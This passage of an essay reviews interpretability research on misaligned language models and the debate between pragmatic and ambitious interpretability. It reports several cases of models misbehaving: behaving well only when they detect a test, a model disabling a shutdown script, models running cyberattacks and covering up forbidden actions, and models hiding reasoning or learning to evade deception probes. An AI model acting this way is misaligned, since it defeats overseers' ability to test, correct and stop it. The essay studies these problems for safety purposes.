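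In ordinary text, one latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the finetuned models behave better. These results suggest that the finetuned models became misaligned because training on bad advice strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned from earlier training text, and that character has bad views on other subjects too. In some models, the latent also became more active when the share of bad training data was too small for the standard behavioural test to detect any misalignment.

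Simpler methods can do much of this. Someone who already has a misaligned model can average its activations on good answers and on bad answers, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) did this, and removing the direction greatly reduced misalignment in a small open model. OpenAI's paper found that finetuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to repair a misaligned model, which requires no interpretability. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

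But a direction that separates good answers from bad ones comes with no explanation of what it represents. The latent came with a large set of texts that activate it, and these led to the idea of a persona. A clever researcher might have got there from the written reasoning, at least for models that write their reasoning down. I would therefore expect autoencoders to be most useful at the start of an investigation, with cheaper methods taking over once someone has a hypothesis. (Google DeepMind's account of its own work supports this.)

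Finetuning also can't always be used to fix a problem. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang in which every training example contained a misleading cue, so there were no clean data to train on. During training, they removed the part of the model's activation space corresponding to the unwanted concept. This prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. The lack of clean data was artificial, but a similar problem could arise if every training exercise contains hints that let a capable model detect that it is in training.

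### When the model knows it is being tested

One safety audit has influenced the field's strategy more than any benchmark. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference in activations between a prompt suggesting a test and a prompt suggesting real use, then subtracted this vector from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind.

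A prompt would be a poor substitute here, because telling a model it is not being tested may well make it more suspicious. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to write for a model that is good at spotting small inconsistencies. So this is a good example of internals beating simpler methods, but not of understanding the model. The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside it, and autoencoder latents worked no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts.

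The 8% figure also needs careful interpretation, because steering can cause bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind notes that several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, one of the behaviours of interest. If researchers try many vectors and keep the one that produces the most misbehaviour, they may have found a vector that makes the model misbehave. They should choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of tests, and only then look at the misalignment rate.

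Some problems can be solved without even a steering vector. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looks like self-preservation. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the cause was a conflict between two of its instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown takes priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

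### Google DeepMind turns pragmatic

These experiences led Google DeepMind's team to announce in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI. The team picks a proxy task, a version of the problem it can test on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and should then have something they can test.

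Google DeepMind gives two reasons. The first is that models have become more interesting to study, since they now show behaviours like recognising tests or gaming their training. The second is that the team was disappointed with progress towards full understanding, including its own. Some of the obstacles it lists are familiar, such as the persistent error of autoencoders, backup parts that hide the effect of an ablation, and the drawbacks of models that are interpretable by design. Another is that current models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, so an explanation of how they produce one token covers very little of what they do.

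The team says it learned little in the first half of 2024 while improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, because nobody could say how useful a given improvement was. It says it learned much more once it asked what autoencoders were good for. It sees ambitious work as one bet among several and thinks a typical researcher would have more impact elsewhere, though it doesn't claim that such work should stop. More controversially, it wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks too.

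### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic's team had been the most prominent supporter of full reverse-engineering. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only that of components.

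Lindsey's reasons are more about what Anthropic needs than about what went wrong. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did such things, a natural question for interpretability. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

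This makes the shutdown case look a bit less reassuring. Reading the reasoning was the easiest method for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model had written out its confusion. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their reasoning becomes less effective, and methods that read activations become more valuable even if they haven't improved. That is a reason to study internals, but not necessarily to explain them completely, since a probe or a rough written description may be enough.

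### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He first draws an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by adding print statements, but each reveals only a little and may mislead. A debugger shows the program's actual state, often revealing several wrong assumptions at once. More behavioural tests may never distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a better opportunity to deceive.

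His second argument is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, much as randomly changing settings can fix a program until the next update. People who know why a method works can at least tell when the reason no longer applies. The Sonnet vector is an example, since nobody knows whether the same method will work on a model that represents tests differently.

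Gao also rejects the charge that the ambitious programme has made little progress and has no way to measure it. He suggests one measure that replaces activations with values predicted from explanations and checks whether the model still works. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that this should make no difference. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions, so researchers have to use weaker versions for now and make progress by moving to stricter ones. As evidence of progress, he compares the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, whose 26 attention heads contain 1,664 channels, with OpenAI's later circuits in weight-sparse models. The later circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test.

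I find the argument about measurement more convincing than the example. The small circuits are in models that OpenAI trained to have them. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, but so far the links between sparse and dense models are weak. Tigges and colleagues, however, have since used the first of his measures to get a real result in their tests of neuron descriptions. Researchers can apparently measure the ambitious programme's progress, though nobody knows how high a score it would need before the understanding became useful.

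Hendrycks and Hiscott had already argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability would never succeed. They describe more than a decade of techniques that attracted attention and then disappointed, with Google DeepMind's retreat from autoencoders as the latest case. They think this was predictable because much of a complex system's behaviour comes from interactions between huge numbers of parts. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across a model's activations as a whole. The Sonnet vector is close to what they recommend, so its success is evidence for their view.

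*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers this sort of criticism by listing practical benefits. In 2013, for example, researchers used a new method for visualising networks to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to Transformers. These are counterexamples to the claim that nothing has come of the work. But each advance required only a partial understanding of one mechanism, which is also what the pragmatists recommend aiming for.

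A more basic disagreement is over whether practical tasks are the right test of interpretability. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability has drawbacks that simpler methods don't, so judging both by the same scores will favour work that beats the baseline over work that produces understanding. This could happen, since a probe trained on known lies could for years outperform an early, crude theory of how models lie, then fail when a model lies in a new way. However, Google DeepMind tried to measure this kind of situation with its jailbreak test, and the probe still did better. Supporters of the ambitious programme can reply that autoencoders are a poor approximation to real understanding. That is true, but it means no experiment with current tools could count against their view.

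A better reason to keep some people working on ambitious interpretability is that a developer who understood the cause of deception could correct it directly, and might not need to train against a detector at all. Several commenters on Gao's essay discuss what happens when developers use a detector to decide which models to keep or how to train them. If training penalises whatever a deception probe flags, the model may learn to deceive in a way the probe misses. The strongest objection, from the same discussion, is that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and can't rule out hidden structure without checking all of it. Someone who settles for a partial but fairly robust answer is doing something quite close to pragmatic interpretability.

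The dispute is therefore partly about how soon the research must produce results. One commenter who supports ambitious work calls an agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Google DeepMind also wants results within about ten years, but gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. AI labour could speed up the work, and Cammarata already proposes having large numbers of AI agents run experiments on neurons and circuits. Gao's next milestone is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.
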